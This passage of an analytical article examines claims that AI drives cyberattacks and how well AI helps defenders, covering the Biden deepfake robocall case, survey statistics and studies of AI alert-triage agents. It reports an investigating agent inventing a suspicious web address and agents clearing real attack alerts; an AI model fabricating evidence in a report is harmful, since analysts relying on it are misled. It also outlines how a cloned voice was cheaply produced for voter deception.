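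Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the order that penalised him, contains unusually complete evidence of how he did it. At 8:57 on the morning before the calls, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance he described as a street magician. At 10:13 the acquaintance sent back two versions of the recording, made with software from Eleven Labs. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. Kramer talked about all this in a recorded interview with investigators, and the security company Pindrop separately concluded from the audio that Eleven Labs' software had generated it.

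There is no serious doubt that Kramer used AI. But voters who answered the phone had only the voice to judge by, and much of the proof came from the people who made the calls, under legal pressure that a private company cannot apply.

The telecom provider in BCG's example is Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls but did not make them, and its own systems were not attacked. Kramer hired the firm Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. Life Corporation sent calls through Lingo, which completed 3,978 of the 9,581 calls.

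American phone companies must attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks to show how far they vouch for the caller ID. The highest of three levels means that the company put the call on the network, knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Lingo gave the New Hampshire calls this level, although the caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo relied on a certification from Life Corporation, its own past research into that customer and the customer's 16-year history, and did not check the number further.

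In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine, arguing that the wrong signature had made other providers less likely to notice that the caller ID might be false. The two sides settled in August. Under the consent decree in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and carry out a compliance plan.

Lingo was therefore penalized for incorrect caller-ID signatures, and would have broken the same rule if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Kramer's $6 million penalty was also for false caller ID, and the FCC notes in his case that such a violation doesn't depend on the content of the call. A separate US law restricts calls with artificial voices. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices, but it based neither penalty on that law. BCG's summary, that attackers used "AI voice cloning to spoof" the calls,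 conflates two deceptions, the cloned voice and the false number.

AI gave Kramer an imitation of President Biden for $150 in 76 minutes, which few impressionists could have matched. Other parts of the plan needed no AI. Kramer wanted a New Hampshire number because people there are more likely to answer a local call, and he put "malarkey" in the script because Biden often says it. Neither penalty required the FCC to show that any voter had believed the message or stayed home, so the case establishes that AI made the deception cheap, but not how well it worked.

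### The hospital attack

BCG offers nothing comparable for the third example, a ransomware attack. The article calls the attack "AI-enabled" and lists the systems it encrypted (electronic records, billing and scheduling). Neither the article nor the release gives a date or a place, or cites an investigation.

Without those details, nobody outside BCG can look for a police statement, a regulator's filing or an analysis of the malware. BCG's label is therefore the only public evidence that this attack used AI. The attackers may well have used AI, perhaps to write the phishing email that let them in, but nobody can judge whether it was decisive without knowing how they used it.

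The scale of the damage also doesn't show whether an attack used AI, because ransomware disrupted hospitals long before criminals had language models. In 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

BCG presumably chose these three cases because they were striking. If the evidence for them is this uneven, it is probably weaker for the incidents that about 300 of the 500 leaders had in mind when they answered yes.

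### From 60% to 89%

In BCG's survey of March 2026, 89% of CISOs reported AI-enabled attacks. Chance cannot explain the 29-point difference between the two surveys, since its margin of error is only about 6 points. CISOs usually know more about attacks than other executives do, so their answers might be better evidence, but what BCG counted as an attack matters at least as much as whom it asked.

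According to BCG, 35% of all the CISOs reported significant operational or financial impact from at least one threat. The rest of the 89%, or 54% of all the CISOs, reported only moderate or insignificant impact.

The 89% also includes problems caused by careless insiders, such as shadow AI and leaks of data into AI tools. A company whose only problem was an employee pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot could be counted, though nobody had attacked it. These internal problems are the easiest to confirm, because the company can check its own records and ask its own staff. BCG's slideshow gives a percentage for each threat, but no combined figure for outside attackers.

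Another result from the same survey makes the 89% harder to accept as a count of attacks. It appears that 80% of organisations rely on incomplete information about AI threats and cannot identify what AI-powered phishing would look like in their own systems. If this figure and the 89% both refer to all 302 respondents, then at least 69% of the sample reported AI-enabled attacks while being unable to recognise AI-powered phishing, since only 11% did not report such an attack. Respondents could have answered "Unsure/cannot say", but at most 11% did.

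Those answers can be consistent, since a CISO may know about shadow AI, or about a deepfake call that an employee reported, without being able to identify an AI-written email. But the two results suggest that many CISOs who said yes to AI-driven social engineering were inferring it from what they had read about attackers in general.

### Was 80% of ransomware "AI-driven"?

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of the paper's four authors were from the cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two were from the cybersecurity company Safe Security.

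The paper's table shows how the team reached that number. It lists eight criminal groups with the number of attacks by each, from 815 for LockBit down to 74 for FunkSec, and the eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272. Once the team had classed a group as a user of AI, it counted every attack by that group, and did not need to find AI in any single attack.

The evidence for classing the groups this way also looks thin. For most of them, the team cites general descriptions, such as advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period the paper covers. FunkSec is the only one of the eight groups that the title of a cited source describes as already using AI. If only FunkSec's attacks counted, the share would fall from 81% to 2.6%. The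 lower figure is no better an estimate, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the classification.

Elsewhere in the paper, Siegel and colleagues call WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs from 2017, examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both spread automatically by following fixed instructions, as computer worms had done since the 1980s. If that kind of automation counts as AI, much malware has been AI-powered for decades.

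Security researchers ridiculed the paper later in 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it gives no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont said that he monitors many of these groups himself and that the claim is untrue. He also said that the paper presents Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for many years, as driven by AI. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, said he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method.

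MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reports that a revised version was in preparation. Siegel defended the paper by saying its main points were more modest: ransomware groups are using more AI, researchers should find a way to measure this, and companies can prepare now.

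The second of those points is fair, but the paper had put 80% in its title and stated in its summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Beaumont's counterclaim also has limits, because someone who follows a gang's break-ins and leaked messages cannot see everything its members ask a chatbot. But he was disputing a precise percentage, and those who published it were responsible for supporting it.

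### What does an AI "link" mean in the 84% claim?

In October 2026 a similar number appeared, this time from a survey. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives the figure as a share of attacks in its headline, but its first sentence refers to the attacks "experienced by 84% of surveyed victims". The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey of IT and security professionals. Semperis sells protection for identity systems, which control who can log in to what.

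The share of companies that suffered an AI-linked attack can differ greatly from the share of attacks that involved AI. Semperis found that 69% of respondents had been targets of ransomware more than once in 12 months. A company that suffered four attacks, one of them involving AI, would count as a victim of an AI-linked attack, though AI would have played a part in only a quarter of its attacks.

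The word "linked" is even vaguer. Semperis describes the attacks as having "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack and that 44% of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems, which add up to exactly 84%. Both percentages probably refer to the same group, because the survey covered organisations that had suffered disruptive ransomware attacks, according to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026).

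Semperis may therefore have added two separate answers, in which case more than half of the 84% concerns attacks on victims' own AI. Semperis doesn't explain the sum, and it could be a coincidence, since one company could suffer both kinds of attack. An attacker who takes over a company's AI agent does use AI in a sense, but stopping that requires different defences from stopping malware written with a chatbot, and a single percentage doesn't separate the two.

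The 44% figure may also be more reliable. A company can examine the records of its own AI systems, but it would need to know what happened on the attacker's computers to confirm an "AI-based" attack. Other survey answers required no technical inference, because respondents who received threatening texts, letters or packages (57%), or whose attackers physically intruded (19%), could report what they had seen themselves.

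Some surveys ask victims for an even harder judgement, which is whether AI made an attack more effective. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on one such study, published in July. To answer from evidence, a victim has to know both that the attackers used AI and how the attack would have gone without it. The FCC could not have said how Kramer's calls would have gone without AI, even after it had read his emails.

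### How far off could the 60% be?

The margins of error in section 1 come from this formula, for a share p in a random sample of n people at 95% confidence:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 500, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For the 50 African leaders it is 13.6 points, because a sample a tenth the size has a margin about three times as wide (the square root of ten).

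The formula assumes that each respondent knows the right answer, as people do when a pollster asks whether they own a car. Leaders who have to guess whether an attacker used AI can err in two ways. They can miss an AI-enabled attack that happened, or report one that didn't. If one knew how often leaders make each mistake, one could work back from the 60% who said yes to the true share:

true share = (share who said yes − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

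The detection rate here is the share of companies with an AI-enabled attack whose leaders say they had one. The false-alarm rate is the share of companies without such an attack whose leaders say they had one. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Leaders' habits | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True share behind an observed 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 83% |
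| Middling | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Quick to suspect AI | 90% | 50% | 25% |

The survey could have produced the same 60% whether five in six companies had faced an AI-enabled attack or only a quarter had. That range is much wider than the margin of error, which is 4 points either way. Surveying 50,000 respondents would reduce the margin of error to less than half a point, but it wouldn't narrow the range or change the table.

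Leaders may also overreport AI attacks, because losing money to a sophisticated AI attack is less embarrassing than losing it to a clumsy email, and because a questionnaire about AI threats prompts them to think of AI. Executives outside the security department may underreport them because they hear about fewer attacks.

There is still a good case for taking the 60% seriously, because leaders can be right that they faced an attack using AI without being able to identify which one it was. Suppose that only 1 phishing email in 100 involves AI, and that a company receives 92 phishing emails in a year. If the emails are independent of each other, the chance that at least one involved AI is 1 − 0.99⁹², or about 60%. Many large companies receive far more than 92. Given how widely criminals now use AI, a leader without proof can reasonably believe that an attack using it has reached the company,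 and on this reasoning 60% is too low.

Some leaders also have direct evidence. Anyone at Arup who learned that the real chief financial officer had never joined the call had strong reason to suspect a deepfake. Other leaders hear from outside investigators or the police. Nobody has a better count for companies in general, because an AI developer sees only its own customers and security firms mostly see attacks serious enough for someone to call them in.

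This defence works, though, only because the definition of an "AI-enabled attack" is so broad. It would include a single email that a criminal polished with a chatbot, even if a spam filter blocked it. BCG puts the 60% beside a $25 million loss and delayed surgery to argue that companies are dangerously exposed. That argument depends on how many companies suffered serious harm that would not have happened without AI. The closest BCG has come to measuring this is the 35% of CISOs who reported significant impact in 2026, but that figure relies on their own judgement and includes impact from careless employees. A survey could get closer by asking those who report an AI-enabled attack what evidence they had, who had checked it, and what AI did in the worst attack.

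## Do only 7% of companies defend themselves with AI?

Surveys disagree even more about defence than about attack, although a company should know its own defences better than its attackers' methods. BCG's 7% ought therefore to be more reliable than its 60%, but 25 days after BCG published it, the World Economic Forum published a figure of 77%.

### The World Economic Forum's figure

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, organisations used AI mainly to detect phishing (52%), respond to intrusions and unusual activity (46%) and analyse user behaviour (40%). The Forum may have calculated these percentages only from organisations that use AI, as it does when it compares industries. If so, about 40% of all organisations used AI against phishing, which is still nearly six times BCG's 7% figure for AI defence of any kind.

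The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 Regional Analysis* (2026), an edition for the Middle East and North Africa, gives the exact question: "Has your organization implemented any AI-enabled tools to fulfil its cybersecurity objectives?" The chart shows only two answers, yes and no. In that region 78% said yes, although the document's summary gives 77%, and the Forum warns that it had fewer respondents there than elsewhere. Because the question covers "any" AI-enabled tools, a bank with AI agents in its SOC would answer yes, and so would a small firm whose only AI was in its email filter.

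AB magazine describes the Forum's respondents as 804 senior executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders from 92 countries. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 77% would be about 3 points, so chance can't explain the 70-point gap between it and the 7%.

### Other surveys

Most other surveys also give figures well above 7%. The accounting and advisory firm KPMG asked 310 security leaders at American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion for its *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026). AI was fully integrated into cybersecurity at 24% of these organisations and partly integrated, in specific areas, at another 53%. The total of 77% is the same as the Forum's figure, but this is probably a coincidence because the samples are so different.

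Some of the highest figures come from Cisco, which sells security products. Middle East AI News' *Cisco* reports that in the company's 2025 index, 96% of organisations in the United Arab Emirates used AI for threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and 93% used it to detect threats. Only 30% met Cisco's standard for mature readiness, so most of the organisations using AI still fell short of it.

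BCG's March 2026 survey of CISOs is also hard to reconcile with the 7%. BCG asked which kinds of provider they used for AI tools. The most common answer was AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at 64%, followed by established security companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft, at 63%. Startups that specialise in AI-enabled security were at 29%. If these are shares of all 302 CISOs, at least 64% used AI tools, and even the startups' share is four times the 7%. BCG's article calls the products "AI-embedded cyber solutions" but puts them under the heading "AI security", so some may protect AI systems rather than use AI for defence.

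One later figure is close to BCG's, but it covers only organisations still experimenting with AI. *Businesses expand AI’s cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows* (Geller, 2026) reports that only 8% of these organisations were deploying AI-assisted cyber defence in KPMG's quarterly AI survey of September 2026. Established users were more likely to deploy such defences, so the share for all organisations must be higher. An earlier survey in the series, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), covered 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries and territories.

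### Who answered

Some of BCG's 500 leaders may not have known what tools their security departments used, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two surveys. If 77% of BCG's companies used AI in defence, that would be 385 companies. Only 35 leaders said yes, so the other 350 would have had to be unaware of their own company's tools. That is hard to believe of people who had agreed to answer a survey on the subject. The Forum also surveyed general executives and still got 77%.

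Company size could explain some of the gap. KPMG surveyed only very large organisations, which can afford more tools and more people to run them, while BCG's sample may have included many smaller companies. But neither size nor ignorance seems enough to explain the difference between 77% and 7%.

### What counts as a tool

Much of the AI in a company's defences comes inside products it already has. Email filters have learned from examples of spam since the early 2000s, and such filters do most of the detection of phishing, the most common use of AI in the Forum's survey. Whether a respondent says the company uses AI therefore depends on whether they count these filters or think of AI defence as something the company must buy separately.

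BCG's earlier research supports this explanation. In the CISO survey of May 2025, Holstege and colleagues found that most organisations planned to get generative AI features from their existing security vendors, not from startups. Half expected to do so within their current budgets. These companies would get AI as an upgrade to a product they already use, possibly without a new purchase for the chief executive to approve or remember.

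Vendors' marketing, on the other hand, may inflate the count. In August 2026 BCG complained that many vendors overpromise on products that "don't truly leverage AI". A security team that believed such a vendor would mistakenly report having an AI tool. The Forum's 77% may therefore include some teams whose products are only marketed as AI, though BCG gives no estimate of how common such products are.

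### How much use counts

The share of companies that defend themselves with AI depends heavily on what counts as use. In KPMG's sample, 77% of organisations had at least partly adopted AI in their defences, but only 24% had fully integrated it.

The 7% figure would be quite believable if BCG's respondents applied a stricter standard and took "AI-enabled defence" to mean systems that act without people. *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says* (Townsend, 2026) reports that only 22% of leaders would use fully autonomous AI for cyber defence. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). The 22% measures willingness, so the share that had deployed such systems was presumably lower.

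| Source | Respondents | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East AI News, on Cisco's 2025 index | Organisations in the United Arab Emirates | Use of AI to detect threats | 93% |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 804 leaders | Any AI-enabled security tool | 77% |
| BCG, March 2026 | 302 CISOs | AI tools from AI developers | 64% |
| KPMG, 2026 | 310 security leaders at large US organisations | AI fully integrated into cybersecurity | 24% |
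| Townsend, on PwC's October 2026 survey | 3,934 leaders | Willingness to use fully autonomous AI | 22% |
| BCG (2025) | 500 senior leaders | AI-enabled defence tools "deployed" | 7% |

It is hard to tell what BCG's respondents counted as deploying AI without the exact question behind the 7%. In the article, BCG advises companies to deploy AI "not as an experiment but as an integral part" of their defences, which suggests that trials and minor features did not count. But BCG writes at the top of the release that "only 7% are using AI in defense". Taken literally, this means that 93% of companies had no AI anywhere in their defences, not even in an email filter.

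The share is almost certainly higher than 7%, and most companies probably had some AI in their defences by the end of 2025. The 7% probably counts only companies that had gone much further, for instance by installing dedicated AI tools throughout the business, and it may be about right for that group. Comparing it with BCG's 60% is then unfair, because a single AI-written email is enough to count as an attack, but an email filter that uses AI is apparently not enough to count as a defence.

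Use of AI defences is also a poor measure of how well a company is protected, since a company can switch on an AI feature and ignore its alerts. It doesn't measure how well the defences work either.

### What do the other 88% plan?

Most of the 88% of companies that plan to deploy AI defences may already have some. Suppose again that BCG's companies resembled the Forum's, so that 77% used some AI. Subtracting the 7% that had deployed it by BCG's standard leaves 70%. Only 5% of BCG's companies neither had deployed AI defences nor planned to. Even if all of that 5% used some AI, 65% of the whole sample, or about three-quarters of the 88%, would be companies that already used AI and planned to deploy more.

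On these assumptions, most of the companies with plans wanted to extend something they already had. That makes their plans more credible, because adding to an existing product is easier than starting from nothing, but it also means the current situation is less alarming.

Planning to deploy a tool is also a weak commitment. Arabian Reseller reports that 70% of Middle Eastern companies prioritised AI for improving their cyber defences, the highest share of any region. The worldwide share was therefore at most 70%, so at least 18% of all companies planned to deploy AI defences without making them a priority. IT-Online reports that only half of African companies made them a priority. Some of the companies that didn't prioritise them may have had more urgent work, such as replacing old systems.

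### Can a quarter be "advanced" if only 7% have deployed anything?

On some readings, BCG's 25% is too high to fit with the 7%. If it means that a quarter of the 500 companies had advanced AI defences, that would be 125, but only 35 had deployed any AI defences.

BCG's Hamid Maher nevertheless applies the African figure to companies. IT-Online quotes him as saying that only 29% of African businesses "have advanced AI cyber‑defence capabilities", but the same article later reports that African organisations consider 29% of existing AI-enabled defence tools advanced.

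The wording about tools, as in BCG's global release, avoids the contradiction, because a quarter of the tools in use could be advanced however few companies used them. But the regional figures would then be based on very little data. If 7% of the 50 African companies had deployed tools, that would be three or four companies, and they would need at least seven tools between them, two of them advanced, to produce the 29% figure. BCG would have had little reason to compare so small a sample with any other region.

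A third reading, that leaders were rating how mature the available tools were, fits the evidence better. Arabian Reseller describes the Middle East's 32% as the share of firms that operate "advanced, widely adopted, and proven cybersecurity solutions". A firm can't make its own tools widely adopted, so the phrase describes a product's standing in the market, and it sounds like the top answer on a maturity scale. The 25% in Creamer Media's account also fits this reading, because it is a share of companies judging existing tools.

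If BCG asked that, the answer doesn't conflict with the 7%, since a leader can think well of a product without having deployed it. It would also match BCG's complaint in the article that the market is full of "early‑stage solutions". But the Middle East's 32% would then measure confidence in the products on sale, and would not show that firms there are better defended.

The Middle Eastern figure could also be consistent with the 7%, because Arabian Reseller does not say that the advanced solutions use AI, and a firm can have excellent conventional security without it. Maher's 29% would still contradict the 7%, because he applied it specifically to AI defences.

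### From 6% to 16%

In December 2026 BCG published what looks like an update to the 7% figure. EconoTimes reports that the share of organisations with funded programmes to counter AI-powered attacks rose from 6% to 16%. The 6% could easily be read as a small correction to the earlier 7%.

The evidence suggests that the 7% and the 6% are different measures. EconoTimes reports the 7% as the share that had deployed AI-enabled defences in the earlier survey, and does not connect it with the 6%. A programme against AI-powered attacks could also work without AI, for example by training staff to call back before they make an unusual payment. Rounding can't explain the difference either, because in an unweighted sample of 500, a rounded 7% means at least 33 companies and a rounded 6% means at most 32.

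The 6% does not appear in BCG's 2025 article or release. It could come from another question in that survey, or BCG could have asked the 1,000 leaders in 2026 what their organisations had a year before. Until BCG links the two figures, the evidence does not support describing the change as a rise in AI defence from 7% to 16%.

Whether the rise from 6% to 16% could be luck is easier to check. For two separate random samples, the margin of error on the difference between two shares, at 95% confidence, is:

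margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

If the 6% comes from the 500 leaders surveyed in 2025 and the 16% from the 1,000 surveyed in 2026, then p₁ = 0.06, n₁ = 500, p₂ = 0.16 and n₂ = 1,000. The margin is 3.1 points, so the rise is between about 7 and 13 points, too large to be plausibly explained by chance in who was surveyed. If BCG instead asked the same 1,000 leaders about both years, the margin would be slightly narrower, but the 6% would depend on their memories.

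The calculation assumes that BCG asked the same kind of companies the same question both times. A change in the mix of companies could also raise the figure. Suppose that 20% of large companies and 4% of smaller ones had funded programmes in both years. The share of large companies in the sample would then have to rise from one-eighth to three-quarters to lift the result from 6% to 16%. A change that big is unlikely between two surveys of senior leaders by the same firm. A looser definition of "funded programme" could more easily have had the same effect, because companies could then count money they were already spending on staff training or fraud checks.

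## What can AI do for defenders, and how well does it work?

Arabian Reseller lists the defensive uses of AI that BCG names as ranking alerts in the security operations centre (SOC), analysing behaviour, blocking deepfakes and identifying fake accounts. In all four, the AI mainly sorts, and a person usually decides what to do with the result. These uses are more modest than BCG's call for companies to "meet autonomy with autonomy", which suggests AI that fights off attacks by itself. In its slideshow on the March 2026 survey of CISOs, BCG puts a fully autonomous SOC at least three to five years away.

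Companies can also use AI to find and repair flaws in software before attackers exploit them.

| Use | What goes in | What the system decides | What a person still does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Records of logins, file access and network traffic | Whether activity departs from the usual pattern | Finds out why | Flags harmless changes; misses intruders who act like employees |
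| Alert ranking | Alerts and the records around them | Which alerts need attention first, or none | Investigates and closes the case | Clears a real attack |
| Deepfake detection | Video, images or audio | How likely a recording is to be fake | Confirms the person's identity another way | Misses fakes made with new methods |
| Fake-account detection | Sign-up details, devices and activity | Whether an account looks genuine | Reviews doubtful cases and appeals | Blocks real customers |
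| Vulnerability repair | Source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Where the flaw is and how to change the code | Reviews and installs the patch | Breaks a feature or leaves the flaw in place |

### Detecting unusual behaviour

An attacker who logs in with a stolen password uses no malware, so a program that looks for known malware finds nothing. Behaviour analysis is meant to catch such attackers. The software records what each user and machine normally does, including when and where they log in, which files they open and how much data they send. It compares new activity with that pattern and raises an alert when the difference is large enough. If an accountant who opens about 40 files a day copies 4,000 at three in the morning, the system flags it, even if nobody has seen that attack before.

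An analyst still has to find out whether the accountant was stealing data or preparing for an audit. People change jobs, travel and work late, all of which can cause false alarms. A patient intruder can avoid detection by copying only 40 files a day, and if an intruder was already inside while the software was learning, it treats that intruder's activity as normal. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems can do worse with new kinds of attack and with harmless activity that resembles an attack.

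### A million events, ten of them malicious

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them are malicious. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, or about 1,000 a day. Even if it also catches all ten malicious events, only 10 of its roughly 1,010 alerts are real, or about 1%.

In general:

share of alerts that are real = (malicious events × detection rate) / (malicious events × detection rate + harmless events × false-positive rate)

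Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to 1 in this example, so the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, 1,010 alerts take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Two analysts can check only 96 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, they will find about one of the ten attacks. If AI ranks all ten attacks among the first 96 alerts, they will find them all without a better detector. But they then depend on the ranking, because they won't check an attack ranked 500th.

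Real SOCs have the same problem. Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Companies' own use of AI adds to the load. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise.

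### Does AI help analysts with alerts?

The strongest experimental design comes from a vendor testing its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without AI, on emails in random order;
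- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue;
- 59 got the same order as the second group, but did not know that AI had produced it.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless, so Bono used the results to calculate what would happen if analysts saw only the rest. Analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it.

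That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on these 93 emails, but only 11 were malicious. The gain was 3.1 times in a more pessimistic calculation, in which the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its warnings were correct and 20% of all emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from keeping emails the agent judged harmless out of the queue, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations. As in the base-rate example, sorting helps most when attacks are rare. When Bono assumed 30% of the emails were malicious, the gain fell to between 2.0 and 2.6 times.

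The agent speeds analysts up but may also lead them to miss more malicious emails. When the agent was 80% accurate, analysts who used it caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, but each person saw only five malicious emails, so the trial could have missed a moderate drop in detection.

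Bono also labelled some malicious emails as harmless to see how analysts would react to the agent's mistakes. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those without AI missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent clears, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But the misled analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and a company would miss all of them if the agent closed them without review. A company could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts.

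In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 SOC practitioners said they had become less worried about false alarms and more worried that relying too much on AI could make them miss attacks.

### When the AI investigates by itself

A newer kind of agent searches the company's records and decides whether to close an alert or pass it to a person. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of building such an agent, using the same language model for each. They gave every agent 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, of which 225 were related to the attack. The agents had to decide what evidence to look for, as an analyst would.

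All five did badly, missing between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. In the base-rate example, even the best one would dismiss four of the ten attacks.

The agents often searched for related activity, found nothing and took this as proof that the alert was harmless. Four of the five agents dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own answer introduced more errors than it corrected. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

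The team then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. One plans the investigation and another runs the searches. Once the planner has committed to a decision, a third agent, which does not share the planner's earlier reasoning, challenges it. A fourth weighs the decision against the challenge and can order more searches. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It worked nearly as well with a small open-weight model, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from how the team organised the work.

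The narrow range of attacks made the test easier, though. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, slightly better than AIDA, although nobody could have known this beforehand. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the sample, far more than in a real SOC.

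*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an agent that investigates security incidents, gives a weaker result on false alarms. The agent recognised 461 of 475 real incidents (97.1%) but rejected only 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). If it performed the same way on the 1,010 alerts in the base-rate example, it would pass nearly all ten attacks to analysts, along with 266 false alarms. That would save most of the work, but about 96% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

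### A year in a working SOC

Laboratory tests cannot show whether analysts would use such an agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. They built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Six analysts used it on 108 alert cases.

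The analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action in about a third of the tickets. They valued the agent for collecting evidence and often trusted their own judgement about what the evidence meant.

The analysts' local knowledge explains much of the difference. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned a tool for making a private computer reachable from the internet. In a company, such a tool could be a sign of an intruder, but the analysts knew that students often set them up themselves. The agent had no record of this.

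The agent also made mistakes. In one case it reported malware on a computer because the alert mentioned that malware as background. In another it invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues had given the agent read-only access, so a bad investigation could waste time but not shut down a server or lock out an employee.

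Analysts hardly used the agent in the first four weeks. Use grew after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which let analysts check a finding without repeating the search. In the last four weeks, they used it on 47.9% of all tickets.

The time savings are less certain. The three main users thought they were saving roughly 30% to 50%. One of them closed tickets with the agent in a median of 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, against their own estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Nobody had timed the manual work, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. The study did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed.

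These studies support using AI to gather evidence and decide what a person looks at first, but they give much weaker support for letting it close alerts without checks. BCG's call for autonomy goes further than this evidence, though companies may sometimes have little choice when attacks take minutes. Some mistakes would also do limited harm, such as wrongly isolating one laptop for an hour.

### Deepfakes and fake accounts

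A deepfake detector is trained on many real and fake recordings. It looks for traces that deepfake software leaves, such as odd edges around a face, lips slightly out of sync with speech or unnatural patterns in the sound. It then gives a score, and someone must decide whether to end the call, refuse the payment or contact the supposed caller another way.

Detectors often do well on recordings similar to those they were trained on. Outside the laboratory, they also have to handle compressed video, background noise and fakes made with software that did not exist during training. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages. The leading open-source detectors' scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did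 better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. These results are a reason to be cautious about laboratory scores, but they may not describe today's products, because both fakes and detectors have changed since then.

False alarms are also a problem for deepfake detectors, because nearly all video calls are genuine. If a company holds 1,000 video calls a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, it will interrupt about ten real conversations daily, and employees may soon ignore the warnings. Calling the person back on a known number is slower, but its reliability doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. A call back could have stopped the $25 million fraud at Arup.

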